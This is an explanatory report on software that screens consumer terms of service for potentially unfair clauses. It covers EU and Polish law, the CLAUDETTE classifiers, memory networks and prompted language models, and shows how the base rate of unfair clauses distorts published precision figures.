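# Automated screening of consumer terms of service for unfair clauses: benefits, errors and oversight

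## What makes a clause unfair, and who checks?

Terms of service are the standard contracts that people accept when they open an account, install an app or sign up for a subscription. Because the business writes them and customers can't negotiate, many legal systems refuse to enforce some of their clauses against consumers. These clauses are called unfair terms, or abusive clauses in Poland and some other countries. Automated screening uses software to check a contract, usually a sentence or a paragraph at a time, and pick out clauses that may be unfair. Academic teams have published tools for this since at least 2017, and Poland's Office of Competition and Consumer Protection (UOKiK) has used one called ARBUZ since 2023.

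Whether a screening program is right about a clause depends on the law, and the law on unfair terms leaves much to judgment.

### The European test

The European Union's rule comes from *Council Directive 93/13/EEC* (1993, since amended), which each member state must write into national law. Under Article 3, a contract term is unfair if the consumer did not negotiate it individually and it creates, against the requirement of good faith, a significant imbalance between the two sides' rights and duties at the consumer's expense.

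The part about negotiation hardly ever matters for terms of service. If the business drafted a term in advance and the consumer could not influence its substance, the law treats the term as non-negotiated, and a business that claims otherwise must prove it. *Unlawful provisions of a contract (abusive clauses)* (Woźna-Burdziak, 2019) describes a company that tried to get around this rule by declaring in its standard contract that the buyer had individually agreed its provisions. UOKiK fined the company for that clause because the company had written the declaration before any buyer was involved.

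Good faith and significant imbalance are the hard parts of the test to apply because neither has a fixed measure. In the Aziz case of 2013, the Court of Justice of the EU told national courts to ask whether a business that dealt fairly with the consumer could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. Polish law words the test differently. UOKiK's *Abusive clauses* explains that a non-negotiated term fails if it shapes the consumer's rights and obligations in a way that is contrary to good customs and grossly violates the consumer's interests.

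An annex to the Directive lists seventeen types of suspect term, including those that limit liability for a consumer's death or injury, demand a disproportionately high sum from a consumer who defaults, or hinder the consumer from going to court. The list is indicative and non-exhaustive, so a term can match an entry and still be fair, or match none and be unfair. Member states may go further and ban particular terms outright. Poland's Civil Code lists 23 examples of its own. According to Woźna-Burdziak, Polish scholars call these grey clauses because a business can in principle still defend a term that resembles one of them.

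Under Article 4, courts may not assess whether the price is adequate or how the contract defines its main subject matter, so long as the wording is plain and intelligible. A subscription is therefore not unfair merely because it costs far too much. Courts can still assess a price term written in obscure language, and a term about how the price may change later does not count as the price itself. A lawyer with the whole contract can draw these distinctions easily enough, but they are harder to draw from a single sentence.

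If a term is unfair, Article 6 prevents it from binding the consumer. The rest of the contract remains binding if it can work without that term.

### One clause put through the test

A clause such as "We may change these terms at any time without notice" is not negotiated, because the provider wrote it for everyone. It sets neither the price nor the main subject of the contract, so the exemption for those terms does not apply. It creates a very clear imbalance by letting the provider rewrite both sides' obligations while the customer stays bound, and it is hard to imagine a customer agreeing to it in a negotiation.

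The annex also suggests that our clause is unfair. Entry 1(j) covers terms that let a business change the contract unilaterally without a valid reason specified in it, and entry 1(k) does the same for changes to the product or service. But paragraph 2(b) exempts changes to the conditions of an open-ended contract if the business has to give reasonable notice and the consumer is free to leave. Our clause promises no notice and gives no reason. If it included thirty days' notice and a right to close the account, a lawyer would have a much harder time attacking it, though most of the words would be the same.

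Real clauses tend to sit between these two versions. Lippi, Palka and colleagues (2018) collected the terms of 50 online platforms for *CLAUDETTE*, an academic project that built one of the early screening tools, and labelled them by degree of unfairness. Twitter's terms at the time included the sentence "the Services may change from time to time, at our discretion". The team labelled every clause allowing unilateral changes "potentially unfair" rather than "clearly unfair", because the Court of Justice had not yet ruled on the point.

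An expert or a screening program can label a clause only as potentially unfair, meaning that it probably fails the test, because only a court or competent authority can find it unfair. Lippi and colleagues give a second reason for this cautious label, which is that unfairness can depend on facts outside the text. A right for either side to end the contract may be harmless in one service but unfair in another where the customer would lose purchased apps or an email address.

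Stating a reason for the change does not always make a clause fair. In October 2026 UOKiK fined four banks a total of more than 147 million zloty over clauses that let them change contracts and raise or introduce fees, some of which allowed increases of up to 200%, according to Rzeczpospolita's *UOKiK uderza w cztery banki. Gigantyczne kary za zapisy w umowach* (2026). One of the banks, ING Bank Śląski, had listed its reasons, including the issue of a decision, recommendation, position "or other document" by a supervisor "or other authorised entity". UOKiK objected to those open-ended phrases, according to netTG.pl's *Te banki stosowały niedozwolone klauzule. Grozi im gigantyczna kara* (2026), citing the Polish Press Agency. To catch the problem, a screening tool would have had to notice two or three vague nouns at the end of a long and otherwise acceptable list. The decisions are not final,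 and the banks can appeal.

### Who may bring a challenge

Individual review is one of two routes European law provides for checking whether a term is unfair. A court examines the term because it matters to one consumer's dispute. The consumer may bring the case or raise the term as a defence when the business sues, and the court can consider whether the term is unfair even if the consumer doesn't raise it. The court looks at the particular contract and the circumstances in which the parties made it, and its ruling binds only those parties.

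Abstract review does not require a dispute. Article 7 of the Directive requires member states to let persons or organisations with a legitimate interest in protecting consumers challenge a standard term before a court or an administrative body. They may also bring one action against several businesses in the same sector that use similar terms. Depending on the country, an authority or consumer associations may bring these challenges, and often both may. Screening software is most useful for this kind of review because the review examines the text of the template, which is all the software has.

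In Poland, the president of the consumer authority, UOKiK, has opened unfair-terms cases and ruled on them by administrative decision since 17 April 2016. Consumers may notify the office of a suspect term, but only the business is a party to the proceedings, and it can appeal to the Court of Competition and Consumer Protection in Warsaw. Woźna-Burdziak notes that the president can fine a business up to 10% of its previous year's turnover, whereas the court that decided these cases before the reform could not itself impose a fine for using an unfair term. Not every member state goes this far, and the Directive lets governments limit fines to terms that national law bans in all circumstances, or to businesses that keep using a term after a final decision against it.

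A Polish decision covers the business that used the term and every consumer who signed that template. In January 2026, UOKiK fined the bank PKO BP nearly 80 million zloty over clauses on changing interest rates. According to UOKiK's *Changing interest rates without clear rules* (2026), the decision could help customers pursue their own claims once it became final. The decision does not cover a competitor that uses an identical clause, so UOKiK would have to find that contract too and open another case.

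### Registers of prohibited clauses

Poland used to have a partial solution to this problem. Before the 2016 reform, a court decided abstract-review cases, and UOKiK entered each term the court prohibited in a public register. According to a citizen's petition to keep the register open, *Petycja w sprawie przedłużenia funkcjonowania rejestru postanowień wzorców umowy uznanych za niedozwolone* (Ziętek, 2025), it held 7,786 entries by November 2025, about 450 of them from banking. Consumers and their advisers quoted entries in complaints and lawsuits, and businesses could check their drafts against the register.

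The effect of a register entry on businesses other than the one that lost the case was disputed for years. Poland's Supreme Court held in 2006 that an entry barred all businesses from using the term, but later came to view it as applying only to the business in the original case. In 2016 the Court of Justice accepted a system that extends entries to other businesses. However, as Ziętek summarises the judgment, a court must look beyond the wording and assess whether the two terms are the same in substance, above all in their effects, given all the relevant circumstances. An authority that automates the comparison should therefore treat a close textual match with a register entry only as evidence.

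The register also had defects as a reference work. Woźna-Burdziak complains of duplicate entries and terms listed without reasoning or context, though Ziętek says that very many entries do include the court's grounds. The register took only cases filed before the 2016 reform, and the law set its legal basis to lapse on 17 April 2026. UOKiK twice proposed a twenty-year extension, but parliament did not adopt it. In a January 2026 letter, UOKiK (2026) said it was trying to keep the data available to consumers after the lapse. Newer findings appear in UOKiK's database of decisions, which give full reasoning but are long and written for lawyers.

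### The law outside the EU

The United Kingdom kept the European test when it left the EU. Its Consumer Rights Act 2015 uses the same language of good faith and significant imbalance, but applies it even to terms the consumer negotiated. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to rule on breaches of consumer law and fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first.

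Australian law has no good faith requirement. A term in a standard consumer contract is unfair if it causes a significant imbalance, if the business does not reasonably need it to protect a legitimate interest, and if it would cause detriment to the consumer. The business has to prove the need. Only a court can find a term unfair, but since November 2023 a business has risked a civil penalty just by including an unfair term in a standard contract. A tool trained on European findings would work fairly well in Britain, but in Australia someone would still have to find out what the business needs a flagged term for, which the contract rarely explains.

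### Why unfair terms persist

Unfair terms were common in the platform contracts that Lippi and colleagues examined, and the reasons they give still apply, even with a legal test, two kinds of review and large fines in place. Consumers rarely read what they accept. A 2008 estimate put the time needed to read privacy policies alone at over 200 hours a year for each internet user. Reading would not change much, since the only alternative to accepting is to go without the service. Most consumers never take a dispute to court, so individual review catches few unfair terms. A term with no legal force also stays in the contract, and a customer who does not know the law will probably obey it.

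That leaves the authorities, which have the power to act but not the staff to read everything. According to UOKiK's report on its activities in 2025, the office had 640 employees, who handle cartels, mergers, state aid and product safety as well as consumer protection. It received 38,742 signals from the market on consumer matters, opened 16 proceedings on unfair terms and issued three decisions. That is a small number even allowing for the size of the cases, and each decision binds a single business. The office also sent businesses 232 "soft calls", informal requests to explain or change their practices, on all kinds of consumer problems. The 50 contracts in the CLAUDETTE collection contained over 12,000 sentences, around 240 each, and providers revise their contracts frequently.

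The CLAUDETTE team divided the work before an abstract-review case into four steps: finding the contracts, searching them for potentially unfair clauses, assessing those clauses legally, and drafting the case. They designed their software only for the search. A senior lawyer would then review only the clauses it flagged, which saves a great deal of time if it flags the right ones.

### Counting a tool's mistakes

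A screening tool flags clauses as possibly unfair, but a flag has no legal force. The tool can mistakenly flag a fair clause (a false alarm) or pass over an unfair one (a missed clause).

Suppose a contract has 100 clauses, of which 10 are unfair, and a tool (an invented one) produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair clauses | 8 | 2 (missed clauses) | 10 |
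| Fair clauses | 9 (false alarms) | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all clauses that are unfair, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Recall is the share of the unfair clauses that the tool flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of the flagged clauses that are unfair, here 8 of 17, or 47%. The false alarm rate is the share of the fair clauses that the tool flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%.

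People often confuse the last two. A false alarm rate of 10% means that the tool flags one in ten fair clauses, not that one flag in ten is wrong. In the table, more than half of the flags are wrong because there are nine times as many fair clauses as unfair ones. The share of wrong flags grows as unfair clauses become rarer. In *Automated Detection of Unfair Clauses in Online Consumer Contracts*, Lippi, Palka and colleagues (2017) marked 333 of 5,103 sentences in an earlier collection of 20 platform contracts as clearly or potentially unfair, a base rate of about 6.5%. With the same recall and false alarm rate, the invented tool would flag about 266 of the marked sentences and 477 of the others, so its precision would drop from 47% to 36%.

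Recall alone is no better a guide. For comparison, the 2017 study included a dummy program that flags every sentence. It had perfect recall, but its precision averaged 7.5% across the contracts.

All four measures also depend on who labelled the clauses as fair or unfair. In both collections, the project's own experts labelled them and counted "potentially unfair" clauses as unfair. A tool that matched their labels perfectly would still flag some clauses that a court would uphold after considering the whole contract and the circumstances.

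## How does a program decide that a clause may be unfair?

A screening program collects a contract, splits it into clauses, scores each clause, ranks them by score and attaches a reason to those it flags. Programs differ most in how they score clauses, and the scoring method largely determines what the case handler (the official or lawyer who reviews the flags) can learn about why a clause was flagged.

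### From web page to flag

The terms of the file-storage service Dropbox, one of the 50 contracts in the CLAUDETTE collection, show what happens at each step.

The program first needs the correct version of the terms. Providers often publish different terms for different countries and revise them frequently, so Lippi and colleagues used the latest version available online to European customers. Twitter's separate terms for EU residents, for example, contained no clauses on courts, governing law or arbitration, so a program that fetched the wrong version could flag clauses that no EU consumer had accepted. An authority with a tool such as ARBUZ also needs a dated copy of the page, because the provider can later change it. If the program keeps old copies, it can compare them with the new page and score only the sentences that changed.

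How the text is divided into clauses can decide the result. Dropbox's terms required lawsuits to be brought in the courts of San Francisco County, California. The next paragraph made an exception for people in places, such as EU member states, where the law lets consumers sue in their local courts. Lippi and colleagues labelled each paragraph separately, so they marked the first as clearly unfair and the second as clearly fair. A lawyer in an EU country who read both would probably not be concerned about the first. The team acknowledged the problem and was looking for ways to use the surrounding text. Longer units would keep a rule together with its exception, but would also make a single unfair sentence harder to detect among harmless ones.

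How the text is split into sentences also affects the measured share of unfair ones. The team's software split the 50 contracts into 12,011 sentences, of which 1,032, or 8.6%, contained a potentially or clearly unfair clause. After the team removed fragments of fewer than five words, 9,414 sentences remained and the unfair share rose to 11.0%, although the contracts were the same.

The program then scores each clause on how likely it is to be unfair and flags those that score above a threshold. Suppose the San Francisco clause scores 0.9. Another Dropbox clause let the company suspend or close accounts, with notice, if the customer broke the terms, created a real risk of harm or loss, or left a free account unused for a year. Suppose this one scores 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5 the program flags both clauses, and with 0.8 it flags only the San Francisco one.

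Ranking puts the highest-scoring clauses first, so that a case handler with limited time can start with those most likely to be unfair. The website that Lippi and colleagues built instead showed every flagged sentence in bold, and visitors who moved the cursor over one saw its most likely category.

Finally, the program attaches a reason. Depending on the method, this may be a category, an earlier case, a legal argument that lawyers wrote in advance, or a sentence that a language model generates.

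### Classifiers trained on expert labels

A classifier learns from labelled examples which wording tends to go with which label. CLAUDETTE is the best-documented classifier for terms of service, and researchers still use its labelled contracts to test newer methods.

Three annotators marked up the contracts in eight categories. Five categories came from earlier work by the legal scholars Marco Loos and Joasia Luzak, and the team added arbitration, content removal and "contract by using".

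| Category | What the clause does | Clauses | Contracts (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limitation of liability | Limits or excludes the provider's duty to pay damages | 296 | 49 |
| Unilateral termination | Lets the provider suspend or end the service or contract | 236 | 48 |
| Unilateral change | Lets the provider change the contract or service | 188 | 49 |
| Content removal | Lets the provider delete the customer's content | 118 | 45 |
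| Contract by using | Binds people who merely use the service | 117 | 48 |
| Choice of law | Picks the law that governs the contract | 70 | 47 |
| Jurisdiction | Picks the courts that hear disputes | 68 | 40 |
| Arbitration | Sends disputes to a private arbitrator before any court | 44 | 28 |

Within each category, the annotators graded clauses as clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair. A clause that let the provider close accounts for listed reasons, as Dropbox's did, was potentially unfair. A clause was clearly unfair if it let the provider close accounts at any time for any reason, or if it excluded liability for physical injury or gross negligence. The annotators always graded contract-by-using and unilateral change clauses as potentially unfair, because the Court of Justice had not ruled on them.

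The team merged the two unfair grades for training, so the classifier never learned to separate clearly unfair clauses from debatable ones. A high score means that a clause resembles those the experts marked as unfair, but the case handler cannot tell from it how much harm the clause does.

The annotators had written the guidelines together and discussed many labels, so their agreement on the 50 contracts would have proved little. Instead, two annotators independently labelled ten further contracts, and the team measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

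kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The correction for chance matters because unfair clauses are rare. Two people who each marked a random 11% of sentences as unfair would agree on about 80% of all sentences, so agreement on 90% would give a kappa of only about 0.49. The CLAUDETTE annotators reached 0.871, which researchers usually regard as almost perfect. Trained people can evidently apply these guidelines consistently, though a court might disagree with the guidelines.

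Most versions of CLAUDETTE reduced a sentence to the words and short word sequences in it. They counted how many times each word or sequence occurred in the sentence and multiplied that count by a factor that was larger for rarer ones. A support vector machine, a standard method for sorting items into two groups, then multiplied each result by a coefficient it had learned from the labelled sentences, added up the products, and flagged the sentence if the total was above zero.

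Suppose that every sentence starts with an invented score of −1.0. The pair "we may" adds 0.4, "terminate your" adds 0.6, "any time" adds 0.5, and no other words change the score. "We may terminate your account at any time" then scores 0.5, and the program flags it. "You may terminate your account at any time" scores 0.1, so the program flags it too, even though it gives the right to the customer. A real classifier has many more coefficients, including some that lower the score, but it adds them up in the same way. Lippi and colleagues found that all three pairs were among the most typical of unfair sentences, along with "sole discretion" and "reserves the".

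The team compared eight systems. It trained and tuned each one on 49 contracts, tested it on the fiftieth, repeated this for every contract and averaged the results. A single support vector machine had a recall of 83% and a precision of 73%. Using a separate machine for each category raised precision to 80% and lowered recall to 78%. Neural networks did somewhat worse, perhaps because 50 contracts were too few to learn from. Since unfair clauses often run over several sentences, the team also tried systems that labelled all the sentences of a contract together. One of these had a precision of 86% but a recall of 69%.

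The best system took a vote among five of the others and flagged a sentence if at least three of them did. Its precision was 83% and its recall 80%. Researchers often combine the two measures into one number, F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 runs from 0 to 1 and drops sharply if either measure is poor. The voting system's F1 averaged 0.805.

Lippi and colleagues had released almost the same scores in 2018. The 2019 journal version added a test on the ten extra contracts, from companies such as Ryanair, Groupon and Zalando, on which the voting system's precision fell to 78% and its recall to 71%. These lower figures are probably a better guide to how the system would perform on new contracts. The annotators had corrected some labels in the original 50 contracts after looking at the errors of early prototypes, which may have biased the labels towards what such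 software can find.

The mistakes show how much the system depended on familiar wording. About 14% of its false alarms concerned responsibility for damage. In one, the analytics company Crowdtangle declined responsibility for losses caused by the customer's own failure to meet an obligation. More than 18% of the sentences it missed concerned user content. Deliveroo, for example, began one sentence by saying that it generally did not moderate its interactive services, and only then mentioned that it might remove content.

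A CLAUDETTE flag gave the case handler the category of the suspect clause. The program assigned categories well. For sentences already known to be unfair, its F1 was at least 0.745 in every category and above 0.93 in four. A category such as "unilateral termination" helps a lawyer find the relevant law, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with this termination clause when the program passed over another one. An engineer can list the word pairs that raised the score, which helps to explain an absurd false alarm but gives a lawyer nothing to put in a decision.

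### Matching against known unfair clauses

A simpler method could use a register, such as Poland's, of clauses that a court or authority has already found unfair. The program measures how closely each new clause resembles those in the register. Nobody has to label a training set, because past findings supply the examples.

Cosine similarity is a common measure of how alike two sentences are. In its simplest form, when neither sentence repeats a word, it is the number of words they share divided by the square root of the product of their word counts. Identical sentences score 1, and sentences with no word in common score 0.

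Suppose that the program has stored the clause "Consumers must bring any claim in the courts of Dublin". For customers who live outside Ireland this is unfair, because it takes away their local court. Now the program meets two new clauses:

| New clause | Shared words | Similarity | Effect on a customer abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers may bring any claim in the courts of Dublin | 9 | 9 / √(10 × 10) = 0.90 | Adds a court and takes none away |
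| You agree to sue us only in Ireland | 1 | 1 / √(10 × 8) = 0.11 | Takes away the local court |

With a threshold of 0.8, the program flags the harmless clause and misses the unfair one. Changing "must" to "may" reverses the legal result but leaves nine words out of ten the same. Giving rare words extra weight makes the problem worse, because "must" and "may" appear in nearly every contract and so count for less than "Dublin".

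Newer programs compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that texts with related meanings get similar numbers. With embeddings, "You agree to sue us only in Ireland" would probably be much closer to the stored clause. But embeddings are less reliable when a small word reverses the meaning, so the "may" clause would probably still match very closely. No measure of similarity helps with a kind of unfair clause that isn't in the collection.

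A lawyer can use the output easily because the program can show the stored clause beside the new one, with the case number and any reasons the court gave. A case handler would spot the word "may" in seconds. Even a good match is only evidence, so the two terms still need a legal comparison. The case handler never sees clauses that the program did not match, so this check can correct the Dublin false alarm but not the missed Ireland clause.

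### Memory networks

A program can also compare a clause with written legal reasons why it may be unfair. Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues (2021) built such a system in *Detecting and explaining unfairness in consumer contracts through memory networks*, using an enlarged CLAUDETTE collection. Four legal experts spent eighteen months gathering and analysing contracts to bring the collection to 100. The team then focused on the five categories in which a clause can be unfair for many reasons.

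They wrote these reasons out as sentences, and the number ranged from seven for unilateral changes to 28 for termination. Two of the termination reasons are that the provider may end the contract without stating grounds and that it may do so without notice. The academic networking site Academia.edu reserved the right to do both in a single clause, so the experts linked that clause to both reasons.

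A memory network is a neural network with a store of texts that it can consult, and here the store holds the legal reasons. It handles a clause in four steps:

1. It turns the clause into a list of numbers, q, and each stored reason into another, m₁, m₂ and so on.
2. It computes how well each reason fits the clause and converts the result into a weight, wᵢ, between 0 and 1. The weights are independent of each other, so a clause can match several reasons or none.
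3. It multiplies each reason by its weight and adds up the results: c = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …
4. It joins c to q and classifies the combination as potentially unfair or not.

The reasons with the highest weights serve as the explanation.

The network can learn the weights by being trained only to classify clauses correctly, which researchers call weak supervision. Under strong supervision, Ruggeri and colleagues also gave it the experts' reasons for each unfair clause. They added a penalty whenever the weight of a correct reason did not exceed that of a wrong one by at least 0.5. If the correct reason has a weight of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.4, the gap is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.3.

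Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues (2020) illustrate the difference in an earlier version of the study, *Memory networks for consumer protection*. They tested both kinds of network on a clause about removing or changing features of a service. The strongly supervised network selected the one reason the experts had given, that the provider could make changes for any reason. The weakly supervised network returned eight reasons, including changes in the law and breaches by the customer, which may be no more useful to a case handler than the whole list.

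Strong supervision also helped to find unfair clauses, mostly in the arbitration category, where F1 rose from 0.35 with a support vector machine to 0.53. The gains for content removal, liability and termination were between 0.02 and 0.07, and for unilateral changes the support vector machine scored slightly higher. All these scores are well below CLAUDETTE's 0.805, partly because the programs had to detect each category separately and the team had left out the three easiest categories.

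The explanations were less impressive. Ruggeri and colleagues compared the network with a dummy program that always gives the most common reason in a category:

| Category | Unfair clauses for which the network gave any reason | Network's top reason correct, when it gave one | Most common reason correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | 55% | 74% | 70% |
| Unilateral change | 87% | 85% | 84% |
| Unilateral termination | nearly 100% | 39% | 39% |
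| Content removal | 15% | 38% | 55% |
| Limitation of liability | 17% | 32% | 68% |

The network beat the dummy program in only two categories, both by a narrow margin. Even that comparison favors the network, because the dummy program was scored on every unfair clause, while the network was scored only on those for which it gave a reason. In the liability category, the network detected far more unfair clauses than it gave reasons for.

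When the network gets the reason right, the case handler sees a specific reason the clause may be unfair, such as that it lets the provider end the contract and states no grounds. This is more useful than a category alone because anyone can check it against the text, and the team added such explanations to the CLAUDETTE website. But the network can only select from reasons that someone wrote in advance. Its last step also uses the clause itself, so the displayed reason may have contributed little to the flag.

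### Prompting a language model with the legal test

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can assess clauses without training on labelled contracts. A lawyer writes instructions, called a prompt, that set out the legal test in ordinary language. The program adds a clause to the prompt, and the model returns a verdict with an explanation. If the law changes, the lawyer edits the prompt.

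Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, tested how well this works using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, fast Google model, with its extended reasoning switched off. Their prompt described the eight CLAUDETTE categories in two groups. Liability, termination, changes and content removal counted as "substantive" unfairness, and arbitration, jurisdiction, choice of law and contract by using counted as "procedural". The model had to put each clause in one of these groups or call it compliant.

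The prompt simplified the law. It called the eight categories "statutory", though they are a research team's working list, and it left out good faith and the exemption for the price and main subject of the contract.

The test used 350 clauses from the CLAUDETTE collection, of which experts had marked 171 as unfair. With the prompt alone, the model flagged 162 of the unfair clauses, a recall of 95%. It also flagged 74 of the 179 fair ones, so its precision was 69%. (These counts follow from the percentages in the paper.) It wrongly classed 51% of lawful clauses about liability or the scope of the service as substantively unfair, as well as 29% of lawful notices about contract updates and 18% of clauses that let either side end the contract.

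Badhe and Tiwari blame written policies for being too general. A rule against limiting liability does not specify how to classify a sentence that merely describes what the service includes, so the model relies on associations between certain words and violations. If they are right, a language model can make much the same mistake as a support vector machine that has learned to treat "any time" as a sign of unfairness.

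The explanation is easier to read than anything the older methods produce. The prompt asked for one sentence on the decisive point, and a case handler can compare that sentence with the clause. But the sentence may read well and still be wrong, and when the prompt is general, the case handler has no specific rule to check it against.

### Learning a playbook from mistakes

Badhe and Tiwari's remedy is a method called LEDGER. It keeps the prompt unchanged and adds a short playbook, a list of detailed rules drawn from the model's own errors. For unfair terms, it worked as follows:

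1. The small model judged 480 labelled clauses with the prompt alone.
2. A stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, received the errors and drafted rules. Each rule had a condition, a verdict and a limit that began "do not apply when".
3. The small model judged the clauses again with the rules in front of it and listed the ones it had used. Within each group of categories, it had to check exceptions before violations.
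4. The program counted how many wrong verdicts each rule had corrected and how many correct ones it had spoiled. It locked the rules with a good record, deleted useless ones and sent the rest back to the stronger model for repair.

The limits and the order are needed because corrective rules can easily introduce as many errors as they fix. When Badhe and Tiwari tested a plain list of rules on a set of hate-speech posts, it corrected 89 wrong verdicts and made 96 correct ones wrong.

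The final playbook for unfair terms had eleven rules. Under one exception, a clause is compliant if it gives customers the right to close their own accounts, unless it also caps the provider's liability or lets the provider end the contract. On 350 test clauses that were not used to write the rules, using the playbook corrected 46 wrong verdicts and made nine correct ones wrong. Accuracy across the three possible verdicts rose from 75% to 86%.

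| | Prompt alone | Prompt with playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair clauses flagged (of 171) | 162 | 155 |
| Missed clauses | 9 | 16 |
| Fair clauses flagged (of 179) | 74 | 33 |
| Precision | 69% | 82% |
| Recall | 95% | 91% |

The improvement is large, but it came entirely from fewer false alarms. Missed clauses rose from nine to 16, which is easy to overlook because the paper emphasises F1 and false alarms. An authority that worried mainly about missed clauses might prefer the plain prompt and accept having to read more false alarms.

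Neither precision figure would apply to a whole contract. Almost half the test clauses were unfair, compared with about 11% in the full test collection, which makes precision look better than it would be in practice. Badhe and Tiwari also chose fair clauses that contained typical trigger words, which makes precision look worse.

The playbook also reflects the judgments of the CLAUDETTE annotators, since their labels determined which verdicts counted as errors. One rule treats a clause as unfair if it lets the provider change terms or prices unilaterally, but not if it "merely explains reasons for updates". A model that applied this exception broadly could miss the ING Bank Śląski clause, which gave a long list of reasons that UOKiK considered too open-ended.

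The case handler now gets a one-sentence explanation with each flag, and usually the number of a rule. The model listed at least one rule for 88% of the test clauses, and the other 12% were clauses it had passed as compliant by default. Badhe and Tiwari warn that the model itself reports these rules, which does not prove that they caused the verdict. But they found that editing or deleting a rule mainly changed the verdicts for which the model had cited it, so the citations are at least informative. The whole playbook is eleven rules in plain English, so a lawyer can read it before anyone uses it and strike out any rule that misstates the law.

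## How accurate are the tools, and what do their scores hide?

In published tests on English contracts, the better tools find about nine in ten of the clauses that experts marked as unfair. They also flag many fair clauses, so in an ordinary contract roughly half of their flags are probably wrong. Some studies report much better scores because the researchers tested the tools on material with a far higher share of unfair clauses than real contracts have.

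### How the mix of test clauses changes the score

*Text to Trust* (Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using language models on the CLAUDETTE collection. With short fragments excluded, the study used 9,414 sentences, about 11% of which experts had marked as unfair.

For the first method, the researchers fine-tuned several existing language models, training them further on labelled clauses. The sample had as many unfair clauses as fair ones, so that the models would see enough unfair examples. BERT, a small model that Google released in 2018, reached 89% on both precision and recall. For the second method, the researchers gave five OpenAI models a prompt that listed common kinds of unfair clause, with no training examples. The best of these, o3-mini, had a recall of 91% but a precision of only 43%.

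Juttu and colleagues concluded that fine-tuned models were the most reliable and that prompting lacked the precision needed for serious legal work. They wrote that they tested the fine-tuned and prompted models on the same clauses, but their figures rule this out.

BERT's precision and recall were equal, so it must have wrongly flagged as many fair clauses as it missed unfair ones. Each kind of error equalled 10.8% of the number of unfair clauses, or 21.6% combined. BERT got 11.1% of all the test clauses wrong, so unfair clauses must have made up about half of its test set (11.1 / 21.6). The figures for o3-mini fit a random tenth of the whole collection, with 103 unfair clauses and 839 fair ones. Flagging 94 of the unfair clauses and 126 of the fair ones would give exactly the precision, recall and accuracy that the paper reports for o3-mini.

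A fair comparison needs the false alarm rate, which does not depend on how many unfair clauses the test contains. For BERT it was about 10.8%, if exactly half of its test clauses were unfair. For o3-mini it was 126 out of 839, or 15%. The precision at any base rate then follows:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Of 1,000 clauses from ordinary contracts, about 110 would be unfair and 890 fair. BERT would flag about 98 of the unfair clauses and 96 of the fair ones, so its precision would be about 50%. The table shows the same calculation for the other models.

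| Model | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision if half the clauses are unfair | Precision if 11% are unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (fine-tuned) | 89% | 11% | 89% | 50% |
| o3-mini (prompted) | 91% | 15% | 86% | 43% |
| o4-mini (prompted) | 90% | 20% | 82% | 35% |
| GPT-4o-mini (prompted) | 90% | 23% | 79% | 32% |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 89% | 26% | 77% | 29% |
| o1-mini (prompted) | 92% | 28% | 77% | 29% |

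BERT's precision is still higher than o3-mini's, but by seven or eight points rather than 46. An authority that chose between them using the published figures would greatly overestimate the benefit of fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning also produced poor results for some models. SaulLM, a larger model trained on legal texts, found 97.5% of the unfair clauses but also flagged about a third of the fair ones. TinyLlama missed nearly half of the unfair clauses. Two versions of Meta's LLaMA classified only 58% of clauses correctly, when guessing would have got about half right. Juttu and colleagues trained the LLaMA models only briefly because they had limited computing power, so these scores are weak evidence of what larger models could do.

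### What a flagged contract proves

The CLAUDETTE contracts average about 188 clauses after short fragments are removed. About 11% of clauses are unfair, or about 21 per contract. BERT would flag 18 or 19 of these, along with about 18 fair ones.

If a company removed every unfair clause from its contract, BERT would still flag about 20 of the 188 clauses. An average contract would draw about 37 flags, so a reader can learn something from the number of flags, but almost nothing from the fact that a contract has any. A survey that counted contracts with at least one flag would count practically all of them.

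Juttu and colleagues also ran BERT on 937 passages from English-language websites, and it flagged a fifth of them. Nobody checked whether the flags were right. If BERT made errors at the same rates as before, about 12% of the passages were unfair and nearly half of the flags were wrong. The paper reports that about 80% of the flagged passages came from pages that were probably real terms of service, but this doesn't show that the clauses were unfair.

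In one flagged clause, the website Plagramme reserved the right to modify its terms "at any time, at its sole discretion" by updating the page. A lawyer would probably want to review that clause, but a tool with almost any level of precision could produce one good example.

### A German test with fewer unfair clauses

The base rate can be lower still. *AGB-DE* (Braun and Matthes, 2024) presents 3,764 clauses from 93 German consumer contracts, mostly with businesses such as online shops, gyms and telephone companies. Lawyers from two consumer organisations marked 179 of the clauses (4.8%) as potentially void, meaning a consumer could probably challenge them successfully in a German court. If BERT kept the recall and false alarm rate it had on English clauses, its precision here would be about 29%.

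The real results were worse. Braun and Matthes fine-tuned a German version of BERT and two other models, trained a support vector machine, and prompted GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model already dated by then. They tested each model on two sets of clauses. One had the natural mix, and the other had fewer valid clauses on common topics, which raised the share of potentially void clauses to about 11%.

| Model | Test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
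|---|---|---|---|---|
| German BERT | Natural mix | 50% | 27% | 0.35 |
| German BERT | Fewer valid clauses | 51% | 57% | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 | Natural mix | 6% | 92% | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5 | Fewer valid clauses | 13% | 92% | 0.22 |

A real test of GPT-3.5 shows the effect of the base rate. With the same model and prompt, recall did not change, but precision fell by half on the natural mix of clauses because it contained more than twice as many valid clauses to flag by mistake. Even on the set with fewer valid clauses, GPT-3.5 flagged 237 of the 308, so it would have saved a case handler very little reading.

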